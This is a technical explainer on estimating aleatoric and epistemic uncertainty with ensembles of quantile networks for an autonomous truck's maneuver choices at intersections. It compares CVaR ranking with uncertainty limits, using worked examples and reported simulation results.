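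The engineers have to reset the thresholds whenever the network, the formula or the number of samples changes. Setting them by rank ("higher than on 99% of familiar approaches") is safer than comparing the epistemic number with the aleatoric one. The engineers should also test on more than one kind of foreign data, including both extreme values and unusual combinations of ordinary values.

None of these tests involved a driving decision, and Mucsányi and colleagues give a reason to think the results may not carry over to one. They compared methods on two similar-sounding tasks, flagging wrong answers and raising accuracy by declining to answer the most uncertain cases. Evidential networks were clearly best at the first but worse than most at the second, because their answers were less accurate to begin with. Likewise, a truck with an estimator that is excellent at flagging bad choices of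 "go" could still make more of them than a truck with a worse estimator.

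## Estimating both uncertainties for a choice of maneuver

When the truck's software chooses a maneuver, the uncertain quantity is the return of each action, a measure of how things will turn out if the truck takes it. A perception network estimates the distance to a car, which a scanner can measure, but no scanner can measure a return, so training has no labels. The return of "go" also depends on what the truck does in the seconds after it.

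Kendall and Gal's recipe of training several networks to output the spread of outcomes, then comparing them, still works in outline. But a learned variance assumes a bell curve, which fits returns badly. In the earlier example, "go" returned 7.7 nine times out of ten and −7.7 otherwise. A bell curve with the same mean and variance puts more than a third of its probability above 7.7, the best possible outcome. Ensemble Quantile Networks, the method of Hoel and colleagues, therefore learns the whole distribution of returns, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning.

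### Learning a distribution through its quantiles

The method describes the distribution by its quantile function, which gives, for each probability τ, the return that is not exceeded with that probability. For "go", this function equals −7.7 for τ up to 0.1 and 7.7 for larger τ.

Quantile regression learns these values from samples by penalizing high and low predictions differently. If the prediction for level τ is $q$ and the observed return is $z$, the loss is

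$$\rho_\tau = \begin{cases}\tau\,(z-q) & \text{if } z \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-z) & \text{if } z < q.\end{cases}$$

At level 0.05, a prediction that is too high costs 19 times as much per point as one that is too low. The average losses for "go" are:

| Prediction | Loss at level 0.05 | Loss at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | 0.69 | 6.93 |
| 0 | 1.08 | 3.85 |
| 7.7 | 1.46 | 0.77 |

The loss is lowest at −7.7 for level 0.05 and at 7.7 for level 0.5, as expected. Raising $q$ slightly raises the loss at a rate of $1-\tau$ for each return below $q$ and lowers it at a rate of $\tau$ for each return above. The two effects balance when a share $\tau$ of the returns lies below $q$.

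The software doesn't wait until the end of an approach to learn. After each second it takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted return that the network predicts for the next state, and treats the sum as an observed return. For two levels τ and τ′, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'}(s',a') - Z_\tau(s,a),$$

where $Z_\tau(s,a)$ is the predicted return at level τ, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the best action there. Each update draws 32 random levels for each side and applies the loss to all 1,024 pairs. The level is an input to the network, next to the traffic state, so a single network can output the return at any level. Dabney and colleagues published this design, the implicit quantile network, in 2018.

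Hoel and colleagues used a rounded version of the loss, which squares errors below a threshold. They set the threshold to 10, the size of the largest single reward, so the rounding affects all but the biggest errors. The minimum of this loss is no longer exactly at the quantile. For "go", the minimum is at about −3.0 for level 0.05 and 6.6 for level 0.5, so the learned curve climbs gradually where the true one jumps. The curve still shows the chance of a crash but makes the worst outcomes look milder than they are.

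### Why one quantile network is not enough

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of outcomes, which does not measure the learner's ignorance. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. After ten heads and ten tails, a Bayesian learner who began with no preference would put the chance of heads at 50%, give or take 10 percentage points. After a thousand of each, the margin is about 1 point. The distribution of outcomes stays at half heads and half tails however many flips the learner sees.

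In unfamiliar states, the spread of one network's quantiles is not a reliable measure even of aleatoric uncertainty. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a lack of data distorts the quantile values and therefore the distances between them.

### Ten networks with frozen partners

Hoel's group used ensembles before it used quantiles. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten networks to drive a 16 m truck and trailer on a simulated three-lane highway. Each network estimated an ordinary Q-value for each action. The uncertainty of an action was the coefficient of variation of its ten Q-values, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) used the same measure at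 intersections in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*.

This method does not estimate aleatoric uncertainty, since ten networks can agree on the Q-value of a risky action. The ratio of standard deviation to mean also becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. A standard deviation of 2 gives a ratio of 0.3 when the mean is 6.2 and a ratio of 20 when the mean is 0.1. This hardly mattered on the highway, where the truck earned a positive reward nearly every second, but returns at the crossing can be positive or negative, so their mean can be close to zero. Ensemble Quantile Networks uses the variance instead, which depends on the scale of the rewards.

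The ensemble again has ten members, but each is now a quantile network. Each member has its own memory of past experiences, and every new experience enters each memory with probability 0.5, so the members train on different samples. This technique, called bootstrapping, matters most where experiences are rare.

Resampling cannot create disagreement about something that no sample contains. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. Every resampled dataset then contains only zeros, and every network may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states it has never visited. They solve this by giving each member a second network with random weights that never change, and Hoel and colleagues do the same. If $T$ is the output of the trained network and $P$ that of the frozen one, member $k$ predicts the return at level τ as

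$$Z_{k,\tau} = T_{k,\tau} + \beta P_{k,\tau},$$

where β sets the weight of the frozen network. Training adjusts only $T$, but the loss applies to the sum. The frozen network is called a random prior, because it stands for a guess made before seeing any data. Here is how it affects two members' predictions for the mean return of "go", with invented numbers:

| | Frozen part | Trained part | Sum |
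|---|---|---|---|
| Member A, car at 15 m/s | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Member B, car at 15 m/s | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Member A, car at 23 m/s | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Member B, car at 23 m/s | −10 | 8 | −2 |

At 15 m/s there are plenty of data, so each trained part has been fitted to offset its frozen part, and both sums are 6. At 23 m/s there are no data, so the trained parts continue as before while the frozen parts change in different ways, and the sums differ by 14 points.

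The trained parts could cancel the frozen parts at 23 m/s by coincidence, so the disagreement is likely but not guaranteed. Osband and colleagues prove that the procedure matches exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise, but for neural networks they have only experiments. The scale β also needs tuning. Hoel and colleagues set it to 300 and warn that a small value gives too little spread to detect unfamiliar situations, while a large one makes it hard for the trained part to adapt to the frozen part.

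Each member also learns from its own prediction for the next state, which passes disagreement backward in time. If the members disagree about the value of standing at the line with a fast car coming, they will also disagree about the value of driving up to the line. Osband and colleagues show that other Bayesian methods can fail to pass uncertainty backward in this way. If a learner fits the value of an earlier state to that of a later one by squared error, and treats the two as independent, its uncertainty about the earlier value shrinks to zero however uncertain the later one is.

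They also object to Monte Carlo dropout, the method Kendall and Gal used. With a fixed dropout rate, copying every training example many times leaves the spread of the answers unchanged, so the spread cannot reflect the amount of evidence. They admit that this proof is somewhat contrived.

### How the training runs

At the start of each simulated approach, the software draws one of the ten members at random, and that member chooses every action until the approach ends. If three members favor pulling out into a certain kind of gap, the car will try it in roughly three approaches in ten, and the results go into the shared pool of experience that the memories draw from. As evidence accumulates, the members come to agree and the car stops experimenting. This method approximates Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. A standard deep Q-network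 (DQN) instead explores by taking random actions, and in these tests it still did so 5% of the time late in training.

Each member receives the list of visible vehicles described earlier. It applies the same filters to every car and keeps the strongest responses, so the order of the cars in the list doesn't matter. Five cars can appear in 120 different orders, and Hoel estimates that training is 120 times more efficient because the members don't have to learn each order separately.

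The reward is again +10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. A near miss doesn't end the approach, so a truck can lose points more than once. The simulation stops after 100 seconds if the truck is still waiting. Hoel and colleagues leave the last experience of such a run out of the memories, because the agent might otherwise learn that waiting ends the task.

Training takes 3 million one-second steps, or about 35 days of simulated driving. On a standard desktop computer, the plain DQN took 12 hours to train, a single quantile network took 24, the ensemble without quantiles took 72, and Ensemble Quantile Networks took 96. Because the networks were trained in parallel, training ten took less than ten times as long as training one. Hoel and colleagues had not tried to optimize the code.

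### Two measures of uncertainty

After training, the truck uses the average of all ten members. For each action, the software computes two variances:

$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big], \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big].$$

The ensemble members' returns are averaged at each of 32 evenly spaced quantile levels, and the aleatoric measure is the variance of those averages. The epistemic measure is the variance across members of each member's mean return.

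The examples below use invented returns for "go" at four equally likely quantiles. In the first, all members predict the same risky outcome:

| | Worst quarter | Second | Third | Best quarter | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member | −10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.5 |

Every member predicts that one attempt in four ends in a crash. The aleatoric variance is (13.5² + 3 × 4.5²)/4 = 60.75. The epistemic variance is 0 because the members' means are identical.

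In the second example, three members each predict a certain outcome, but not the same one:

| | Worst quarter | Second | Third | Best quarter | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Member B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Member C | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The averaged return is 2 at every level, so the aleatoric variance is 0. The means differ from their average by 6, 0 and −6, which gives an epistemic variance of 24.

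The measures work as intended in both cases. In the third example, two members disagree about the danger but have the same mean:

| | Worst quarter | Second | Third | Best quarter | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | −10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Member B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | −3.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 3.5 |

The epistemic variance is 0, although one member predicts a crash in a quarter of cases and the other predicts none. The aleatoric variance is only 15.2, because averaging over the members reduces the effect of the crashes the first member predicts.

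### The missing part

This result follows from Hoel and colleagues' two formulas, though they do not present such a case. Pooling all eight returns in the third example gives a total variance of 30.4. The two measures add up to 15.2, so they account for only half of the total.

The total variance can be split exactly into two parts in two ways. The first averages the members' returns at each quantile level, takes the variance of those averages across levels, and adds the members' disagreement at each level, averaged over the levels. The second, from Kendall and Gal, adds the average of the members' own variances to the variance of their means. Ensemble Quantile Networks takes the aleatoric part from the first split and the epistemic part from the second, so it leaves out disagreement about the shape of the distribution. Clements and colleagues had already proposed the same aleatoric measure,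 but they paired it with the disagreement at each level and proved that their two parts add up to the total.

| Split applied to the third example | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel and colleagues | 15.2 | 0 | 15.2 |
| Clements and colleagues | 15.2 | 15.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of variances, variance of means | 30.4 | 0 | 30.4 |

If only one member predicts the danger, the gap grows as a share of the total variance as the ensemble gets larger. Suppose one member out of ten predicts −10, 8, 8, 8 and the other nine predict a flat 3.5. The aleatoric variance drops to 0.6 and the epistemic variance is still 0, while the total is 6.1. Clements and colleagues' epistemic measure accounts for all of the missing 5.5.

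The members' means will rarely match this exactly. With random priors, members that disagree about the shape of the distribution in an unfamiliar situation will usually also disagree about its mean, so the epistemic measure should still rise. It is least reliable when a rare danger affects the worst outcomes but barely changes the average, and a driving system should detect such dangers. The measure of Clements and colleagues uses the same outputs, so adding it would require no further training.

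Clements and colleagues also tested whether it helps to average the quantiles across ensemble members before taking their variance. In a small grid world, an agent could walk along a cliff edge, where wind sometimes blew it off, or take a slightly longer safe route. A risk-averse agent that used the spread of a single network's quantiles overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty. It took longer to find the safe route and fell more often during training than an agent that used the averaged quantiles.

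### Delays and rare crashes

The aleatoric measure is a variance, so harmless surprises raise it as well as dangerous ones, and its value alone doesn't show which kind is present. Suppose the truck waits and is equally likely to get across after 5 seconds or after 20. The returns are 7.7 and 3.6, with a variance of 4.2. Crossing immediately with a 1.8% chance of a crash has the same variance.

The lowest of the 32 levels is 1/32, or about 3%. If "go" has a 2% chance of a crash, an exact quantile function equals 7.7 at all 32 levels, so the estimated aleatoric variance is zero. The rounded loss happens to help, because it pulls the learned value at the lowest level down to about 1.7. A designer who cares about risks below a few percent needs more levels, especially near zero.

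### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later driving systems kept the ensemble of return distributions but changed the measures, mostly to focus on bad outcomes. They use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst x% of outcomes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines quantile networks with random priors, as Hoel and colleagues do, but its software chooses a continuous acceleration and steering angle instead of one of three maneuvers. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the standard deviation of the ensemble members' CVaRs. The same group extended the system in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses five members and computes CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes. The extended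 system measures aleatoric uncertainty as the average variance within each member's own worst quarter, so the aleatoric and epistemic variances add up to a total by construction.

This detects the disagreement in the third example, where one member's worst quarter averages −10 and the other's 3.5, giving an epistemic variance of 45.6. But the first example now comes out as completely certain, because each member's worst quarter is all crashes and has no variance. At a crash probability of 10% and returns of ±7.7, crashes make up 40% of the worst quarter and the aleatoric variance is about 57, so the measure falls to zero as the crash probability rises from 10% to 25%. The policy maximizes CVaR and would normally avoid such an action, but the measure can't serve as a danger signal on its own.

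Both systems then merge the two parts into a single number, so the software that receives it can no longer determine whether to be cautious or to distrust the estimate. They also train every member toward the ensemble's average prediction for the next state, whereas in Hoel and colleagues' method each member uses its own prediction. Osband and colleagues' argument implies that a shared target passes less disagreement back to earlier states. The random priors and different samples still make the members' predictions differ, so how much disagreement is lost is an open question.

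Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, applied the approach to a camera image and a laser scan in the driving simulator CARLA instead of exact vehicle positions. Their ensemble members are separate output heads on a shared encoder, which saves computation. They measured aleatoric uncertainty as Hoel and colleagues did, but only over the low quantiles of the chosen action. They tried two measures of epistemic uncertainty, the variance of the heads' CVaRs and the average distance between the heads' quantile functions (the Wasserstein distance). This distance is 6.75 in the third example, so it also detects disagreement about the shape of the distribution.

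With the same training settings, the CVaR version succeeded in 61% of runs in the densest traffic and the distance version in 58%. The distance version also reached 61% under different settings, so neither is clearly better. Both versions average over all actions, which suits a system that checks whether a state is familiar. For the truck, averaging could hide strong disagreement about "go" when there is agreement about "stop".

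### Checking the returns against what happens

These formulas cannot correct a return distribution that the networks learned incorrectly. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked 33 distributional agents, some built on implicit quantile networks, on three simplified Atari games. Prasad restarted the games from selected moments, 2,000 times for each of the two best actions, and compared the actual returns with the predicted distributions.

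The test concerned risk trade-offs, where one action is better at some quantiles and worse at others. An example is the choice between a sure 3.5 and a gamble with equally likely outcomes of −10, 8, 8 and 8. Prasad measured a trade-off by the average distance between the two quantile functions minus the difference between their means, which is 6.75 in this example. Simulations refuted 40% to 95% of the top 2% of predicted trade-offs in each run, depending on the game and the type of agent, and confirmed almost none. In some Breakout positions, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 simulated futures were identical, yet the network predicted wide, differing distributions for the two actions.

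Prasad also built a corridor in which the agent repeatedly chose between a safe reward and a real gamble. The same kind of network learned the risks well there. The test confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs, and the correlation between predicted and true trade-offs was around 0.9. The crossing probably resembles the corridor more than the games, because a hidden car can change the return from nearly +10 to nearly −10, but that is a guess until someone runs the test on the crossing.

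Averaging the quantile functions of five networks, as Ensemble Quantile Networks does with ten, reduced the share of refuted trade-offs from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The five networks shared one memory, so the experiment did not test separate memories and random priors.

A driving team could run this check on the truck's simulator by forcing "go" 60 m from the crossing a few thousand times and letting the trained software drive from there. Prasad describes two mistakes. Copying a simulator can also copy its random number generator, so every run replays the same future and the true risk appears to be zero. And with only 200 runs per action, two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs seemed to be confirmed, but only because of random differences between samples.

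The team can use the same runs to test the epistemic measure. The ten members' average prediction should be further from the simulated average return in states where they disagree than in states where they agree. The team can include cars at 23 m/s, since a simulator can produce them on demand.

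## Choosing a maneuver from the estimates

For each action, the truck's software has a distribution of returns and a measure of how much its ten networks disagree. A rule that takes the action with the highest average return doesn't account for the spread of the returns or the disagreement. The software can instead rank the actions by their bad outcomes, or it can keep ranking by the average and refuse any decision whose uncertainty exceeds a limit. Hoel and colleagues tested both methods at the crossing.

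### Ranking actions by their bad outcomes

Suppose "go" returns −10 with a probability of 10% and 8 otherwise, while "stop" returns 5 for certain. The average for "go" is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2, so a rule based on averages picks "go". CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of the outcomes. The worst half of the outcomes of "go" consists of the 10% that end in a crash and another 40% that go well, so its CVaR at α = 0.5 is

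$$\frac{0.1\times(-10)+0.4\times 8}{0.5}=4.4.$$

"Stop" always returns 5, so its CVaR is 5 for every α. The CVaR of "go" is 8 − 1.8/α for any α of at least 0.1, so a rule based on CVaR picks "stop" when α is below 0.6. A smaller α makes the rule more cautious, and α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

A quantile network can estimate both the average return and CVaR without extra parts. The software draws random quantile levels between 0 and 1 for the average return and between 0 and α for CVaR.

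Hoel and colleagues first compared α = 1 with α = 0.5 in light traffic, using a single quantile network instead of the full ensemble. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new approaches in the SUMO traffic simulator. The cars again ignored the truck, which inflates the collision rates.

With α = 1, the truck drove at full speed whenever it saw no car. It collided in 10.8% of the runs and took 15.8 seconds on average to cross. With α = 0.5, it collided in 0.1% of the runs and took 24.0 seconds. In one run where the α = 1 version hit a hidden car, the quantile functions of both versions showed a small chance of a negative return, so the collision came from the rule for choosing a maneuver, not from the estimates.

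A rough calculation explains why halving α made such a difference. Crossing 8 seconds later multiplies the reward by 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so slowing down reduces the return by about a third. Suppose racing through ends in a crash with probability $p$, and a crash returns the negative of a success. The risk of a crash then reduces the average return by a fraction $2p$ and the CVaR by $2p/\alpha$. Racing has the higher average return until $p$ reaches about 17%, but the higher CVaR at α = 0.5 only until $p$ reaches about 8%. The measured crash rate of 10.8% lies between these thresholds.

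By the same arithmetic, an agent trained with α = 0.5 would go back to racing through if traffic thinned until that caused a crash in only 5% of runs. A fixed α sets how much extra weight the agent gives bad outcomes when it compares them with the time saved, but it does not cap the crash rate.

### Refusing decisions that are too uncertain

The second approach needs no change to the training. The software picks the action with the highest average return and then checks the two uncertainty measures for that action against limits:

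$$\text{action}=\begin{cases}\text{highest average return} & \text{if aleatoric} < \sigma_a^2 \text{ and epistemic} < \sigma_e^2\\ \text{fallback maneuver} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Hoel and colleagues report the limits as standard deviations, so an aleatoric limit of 1.5 allows a variance of up to 2.25. In the run where the software mistook a slow car for a turning one, the aleatoric variance of "go" was 12.0, which is a standard deviation of about 3.5. Any limit below that would have prevented the crash, since the truck was moving at 1 m/s and would have stopped at the line.

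If a success returns 7.7 and a crash −7.7, as in the earlier example, an aleatoric limit of 4 rejects "go" when the chance of a crash exceeds about 7%, and a limit of 1.5 rejects it at about 1%. The 32 quantile levels resolve such small risks only roughly. Harmless delays also count toward the limit. The earlier example's wait of either 5 or 20 seconds has a variance of 4.2, which exceeds the 2.25 allowed by a limit of 1.5. This may be one reason why the strictest limits make the truck wait so long.

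The fallback is "stop" while the truck can still halt before the line, and the agent's own choice after that. Always falling back to "stop" would be dangerous because, once the truck is past the line, the simulator treats it as full braking. A truck moving at 7 m/s would stop after 8 m, with its 12 m body across lanes where cars arrive at up to 15 m/s. If it kept going at 7 m/s, it would clear a 7 m wide road in less than three seconds.

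Under this exception, the software can act on estimates it has just rejected. For example, the truck may be 30 m from the line at 15 m/s, and need 37.5 m to stop, when an unusually fast car comes into view and raises the epistemic measure. A limit protects the truck only if the uncertainty exceeds it early enough for the truck to stop. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to have a more advanced fallback, such as one that plans a safe stopping path, though they don't think it would change their results much. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests safety rules in simulated driving, acknowledges that its theory similarly assumes a feasible fallback action exists.

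### Collisions against waiting time

Hoel and colleagues compared many settings in dense traffic, where the obstacles are also farther from the crossing. The table shows some of these settings, with each figure averaged over five seeds.

| Software | Rule for choosing | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | Highest average | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| One quantile network | Highest average | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
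| One quantile network | CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| One quantile network | CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| One quantile network | Aleatoric limit 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| One quantile network | Aleatoric limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | Highest average | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | Aleatoric limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Networks | Aleatoric limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
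| Ensemble Quantile Networks | Aleatoric limit 1.5, epistemic limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

For a single network, the aleatoric limit did slightly better than CVaR. Both rules can bring collisions down to 0.2%, but the crossing time is almost 6 seconds shorter with the limit.

The ensemble performs best with both limits. With only the aleatoric limit, set at 1.5, the truck collided in 0.3% of runs, or about 15 of the 5,000 across the five seeds. Adding the epistemic limit removed these collisions and lengthened the average crossing by only 1.7 seconds. Tightening the aleatoric limit to 1.0 instead also removed them, but took almost 24 seconds more. All these runs used the same kind of traffic as in training, so the epistemic limit must have responded to something other than speeding cars. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks'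 estimates for them never converge.

The table also shows that, with only an aleatoric limit, the single network had about as few collisions (0.2%) as the ensemble and crossed 8 seconds faster. So the ensemble's advantage under a limit comes from the epistemic measure, and that advantage was reported for only one pair of limits.

Even if all 5,000 runs were independent, a result with no collisions would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,700. The runs were not fully independent, because five trained agents faced the same 1,000 approaches. A rate of one collision in 1,700 crossings would be far too high for a truck that passes dozens of junctions a day.

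### Why the CVaR level is hard to change after training

A designer can change either limit on a finished agent in a moment. Changing α is harder. Hoel and colleagues argue that the agent needs new training for each level, and they demonstrate this with a problem that has only two decisions. Hoel also uses it in the thesis. The names of the actions here are invented:

| Decision | Action | Result |
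|---|---|---|
| First | Advance | +1, and the second decision follows |
| First | Leave | 0, and the problem ends |
| Second | Gamble | +4 or −2 with equal chances |
| Second | Decline | 0 |

An agent that maximizes its average return advances and then gambles, because the gamble is worth 1 on average. A cautious agent with α = 0.5 considers only the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, worth −2, so it should decline. Since it can rely on declining later, it should advance first and collect a guaranteed 1.

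Suppose the designer instead trains the agent to maximize its average total and applies CVaR only afterwards. The network's predictions for "advance" then include the gamble, giving a total of 5 or −1 with equal chances. The worst half of that is −1, which is less than the 0 for leaving, so the agent leaves. It does so even though it would have refused the gamble after advancing, because CVaR applies to that choice too. The CVaR of the gamble is negative when α is below 0.75, and the CVaR of "advance" computed from the network's predictions is negative when α is below 0.6.

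Hoel and colleagues direct this criticism at *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, 2019), which studied turning at a T-junction. They say that this earlier work used an implicit quantile network, but it used an older design with 200 fixed quantile levels. The criticism applies to both designs. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that decisions may be inconsistent over time if the agent does not consider risk during training, and they accept this so that they can adapt the risk level to the traffic on the road.

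Bernhard and colleagues simulated a car that starts from standstill and must merge into traffic that has the right of way. In half of the runs, all the other drivers are passive and brake for a car in their lane. In the other half, all of them are aggressive and do not brake. The agent doesn't know which kind it faces. It was trained to maximize average return, then tested 10,000 times in each of four turning scenarios. Choosing actions by CVaR with α = 0.7 instead of by average return reduced collisions from 1.68% to 0.70%, but raised the average time to cross from 5.16 to 6.19 seconds.

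Nearly all the extra time came from one scenario, a right turn into a platoon of cars, where the crossing time rose from 6.98 to 10.83 seconds and collisions fell from 1.15% to zero. In the other three, CVaR added about a tenth of a second and prevented 43% to 87% of the collisions. In one run, the agent that used averages chose full acceleration 1.2 seconds after the start and crashed, while the agent that used CVaR accelerated more gently at the same moment and crossed without crashing.

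So the shortcut worked reasonably well there, even though it can fail in principle. The long waits in front of the platoon could mean that the network overrated the risk of moving up, but they could also be justified caution. The choice of risk measure mattered a great deal in front of the platoon. Bernhard and colleagues also tried the Wang measure, which reweights the whole distribution toward bad outcomes instead of cutting it off. It did about as well as CVaR in three scenarios, but in front of the platoon the car did not cross within the allowed 14 seconds in any run.

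Limits applied after training also rely on the same outdated distribution, a problem that Hoel and colleagues do not raise about their own method. In the two-decision problem, the predicted returns for "advance" are 5 and −1, with a standard deviation of 3. An agent with an aleatoric limit below 3 would refuse to advance, and if its fallback is to leave, it would get 0 instead of 1. At the crossing, the estimated variance of "go" likewise assumes that the truck will drive on without limits, although the limits could stop it a second later. A designer can tune the limits after training, as Hoel and colleagues claim, but the estimates become less accurate the more often the fallback takes over.

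*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) trained an agent in the driving simulator CARLA using average returns, then ranked its actions by a low quantile of their estimated returns. This more cautious version did better on almost every safety measure, but it hit other cars more often, though with about half the impact.

Two later approaches train one agent for many levels of caution. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) draws a new CVaR level α between 0 and 1 at the start of each training run, so that the designer can set the level later. The network therefore trains on both bold and cautious driving. Its predictions match a particular α only if α is also an input to the network, since otherwise they blend returns from many levels of caution. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional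 Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object that even randomly drawn CVaR levels cover only a narrow family of attitudes to risk. They vary the weights on all the quantiles during training, and the trained agent chooses the action that does best under the least favorable weights.

### Traffic unlike the training

Hoel and colleagues examined the epistemic limit on its own in the test with crossing cars of up to 25 m/s, where the truck starts with a clear view. They ran this test with Ensemble Quantile Networks and with a simpler ensemble that estimates only average returns.

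Without a limit on epistemic uncertainty, both ensembles had more collisions as the cars got faster. With a strict limit, collisions stayed close to zero, but the truck more often failed to cross within 100 seconds. In the run with a car at 23 m/s, the simpler ensemble's variance for "go" was 57.8. The truck pulled out and crashed when there was no limit, but a limit of 4, which allows a variance of up to 16, kept it at the line.

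The number of collisions is not enough to judge the truck, because a truck that never moved would have none. It also matters whether the truck still accepts gaps between ordinary cars. If speeds were still spread evenly between 10 m/s and the new maximum, as in training, a third of the cars in the fastest test would have been driving at speeds seen in training. But the rising number of timeouts shows that the truck often found no gap it would accept. On a real road, it would then need another way to proceed, such as help from a remote operator.

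The test also showed that an ensemble can drive well in familiar traffic but fail to flag unfamiliar situations reliably. Hoel and colleagues varied the number of networks and the weight β of their frozen partners. Both had a fairly small effect on driving in ordinary traffic, but when either was too low, the ensemble did not flag the fast cars reliably.

The two studies from 2020 had already tested limits on epistemic uncertainty, measured as the coefficient of variation of the ten Q-values. Their software instead discards every action whose uncertainty is over the limit and takes the best of the rest, using the fallback only if no action is left.

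In the highway study, Hoel and colleagues trained the truck among cars driving at 15 to 35 m/s. Late in training, the uncertainty of the chosen action settled at around 0.01 in ordinary traffic, so they set the limit at 0.02. The fallback was to stay in the lane and brake at 4 m/s². They then put the trained truck in three situations that it had never met:

- *A stopped vehicle.* It stood 300 m ahead in the truck's lane, and slower cars in the next lane prevented a lane change. A plain DQN braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's highest Q-value was for keeping its speed, which would also have led to a crash, but its uncertainty exceeded the limit as soon as the vehicle came within the 200 m sensor range. From 25 m/s, hard braking needs 78 m, so the truck had plenty of room.
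- *A speeding car.* It came up from behind at 55 m/s in the lane the truck wanted to use for overtaking. The plain DQN changed lanes and caused a crash. For the ensemble, the uncertainty of changing lanes was above 0.025 and that of braking gently in the lane was about 0.015, so the truck stayed where it was until the car had passed.
- *Oncoming traffic* on a one-way road. The uncertainty was above 0.2, ten times the limit.

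The margins differ widely. The alarm could hardly have missed the oncoming vehicle, but a limit of 0.03 instead of 0.02 might have let the truck change lanes despite the speeding car. These were individual situations, so they show that the alarm can work but not how often it does.

Hoel and colleagues mention a graded alternative to the hard limit $c_{\text{limit}}$ for fallback systems that can use one. This confidence value is $1-(c-c_{\min})/(c_{\text{limit}}-c_{\min})$, where $c$ is the action's uncertainty and $c_{\min}$ is the lowest uncertainty the designer expects. With $c_{\min}$ = 0.01, braking gently for the speeding car would have a confidence of 0.5, and changing lanes would have −0.5 or less.

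In an intersection study from the same year, Hoel and colleagues trained a car among traffic moving at 8 to 12 m/s, then tested it with all the other cars driving at one fixed speed, which they varied from 10 to 20 m/s. In ordinary test runs, 99% of the chosen actions had an uncertainty below 0.15, so they set the limit for switching to the fallback at 0.2. This limit removed every collision in the 100 test runs with familiar traffic and most collisions at higher speeds. The fallback took over in more of the runs as the other cars got faster.

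In one of the collisions in familiar traffic, the car failed to brake early enough and got into a position from which it could not avoid a crash. Its uncertainty had already risen sharply while it was making the wrong choices. With the limit in place, it braked in time.

These results are partly due to the fallback, which was to give way with braking of up to 10 m/s², about the most a good car can manage on a dry road. Such a car stops from 10 m/s in 5 m, while the truck, at 3 m/s², needs nearly 17 m. With weaker brakes, the same alarm would have come too late more often.

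### Two limits or one

Hoel and colleagues' system estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately and sets a limit on each, but exceeding either limit triggers the same fallback. A single limit on total uncertainty might have worked just as well, but they did not test this.

A decision passes the pair of limits if its aleatoric variance is below 2.25 and its epistemic variance is below 1.0. A single limit on the sum of the variances would have to be 1.0 to reject everything the pair rejects, because the pair rejects a decision with an epistemic variance of 1.0 and no aleatoric variance. But a limit of 1.0 on the sum rejects every decision that an aleatoric limit of 1.0 rejects, and more, and the truck with that aleatoric limit took 71.1 seconds to cross instead of 48.9. So a single limit that was equally strict about epistemic uncertainty would probably have made the truck much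 slower.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a looser limit on the sum, say 2.5, might also have prevented every collision. It would have allowed some decisions that the pair of limits rules out, and those might have been harmless. Both possibilities would need to be tested.

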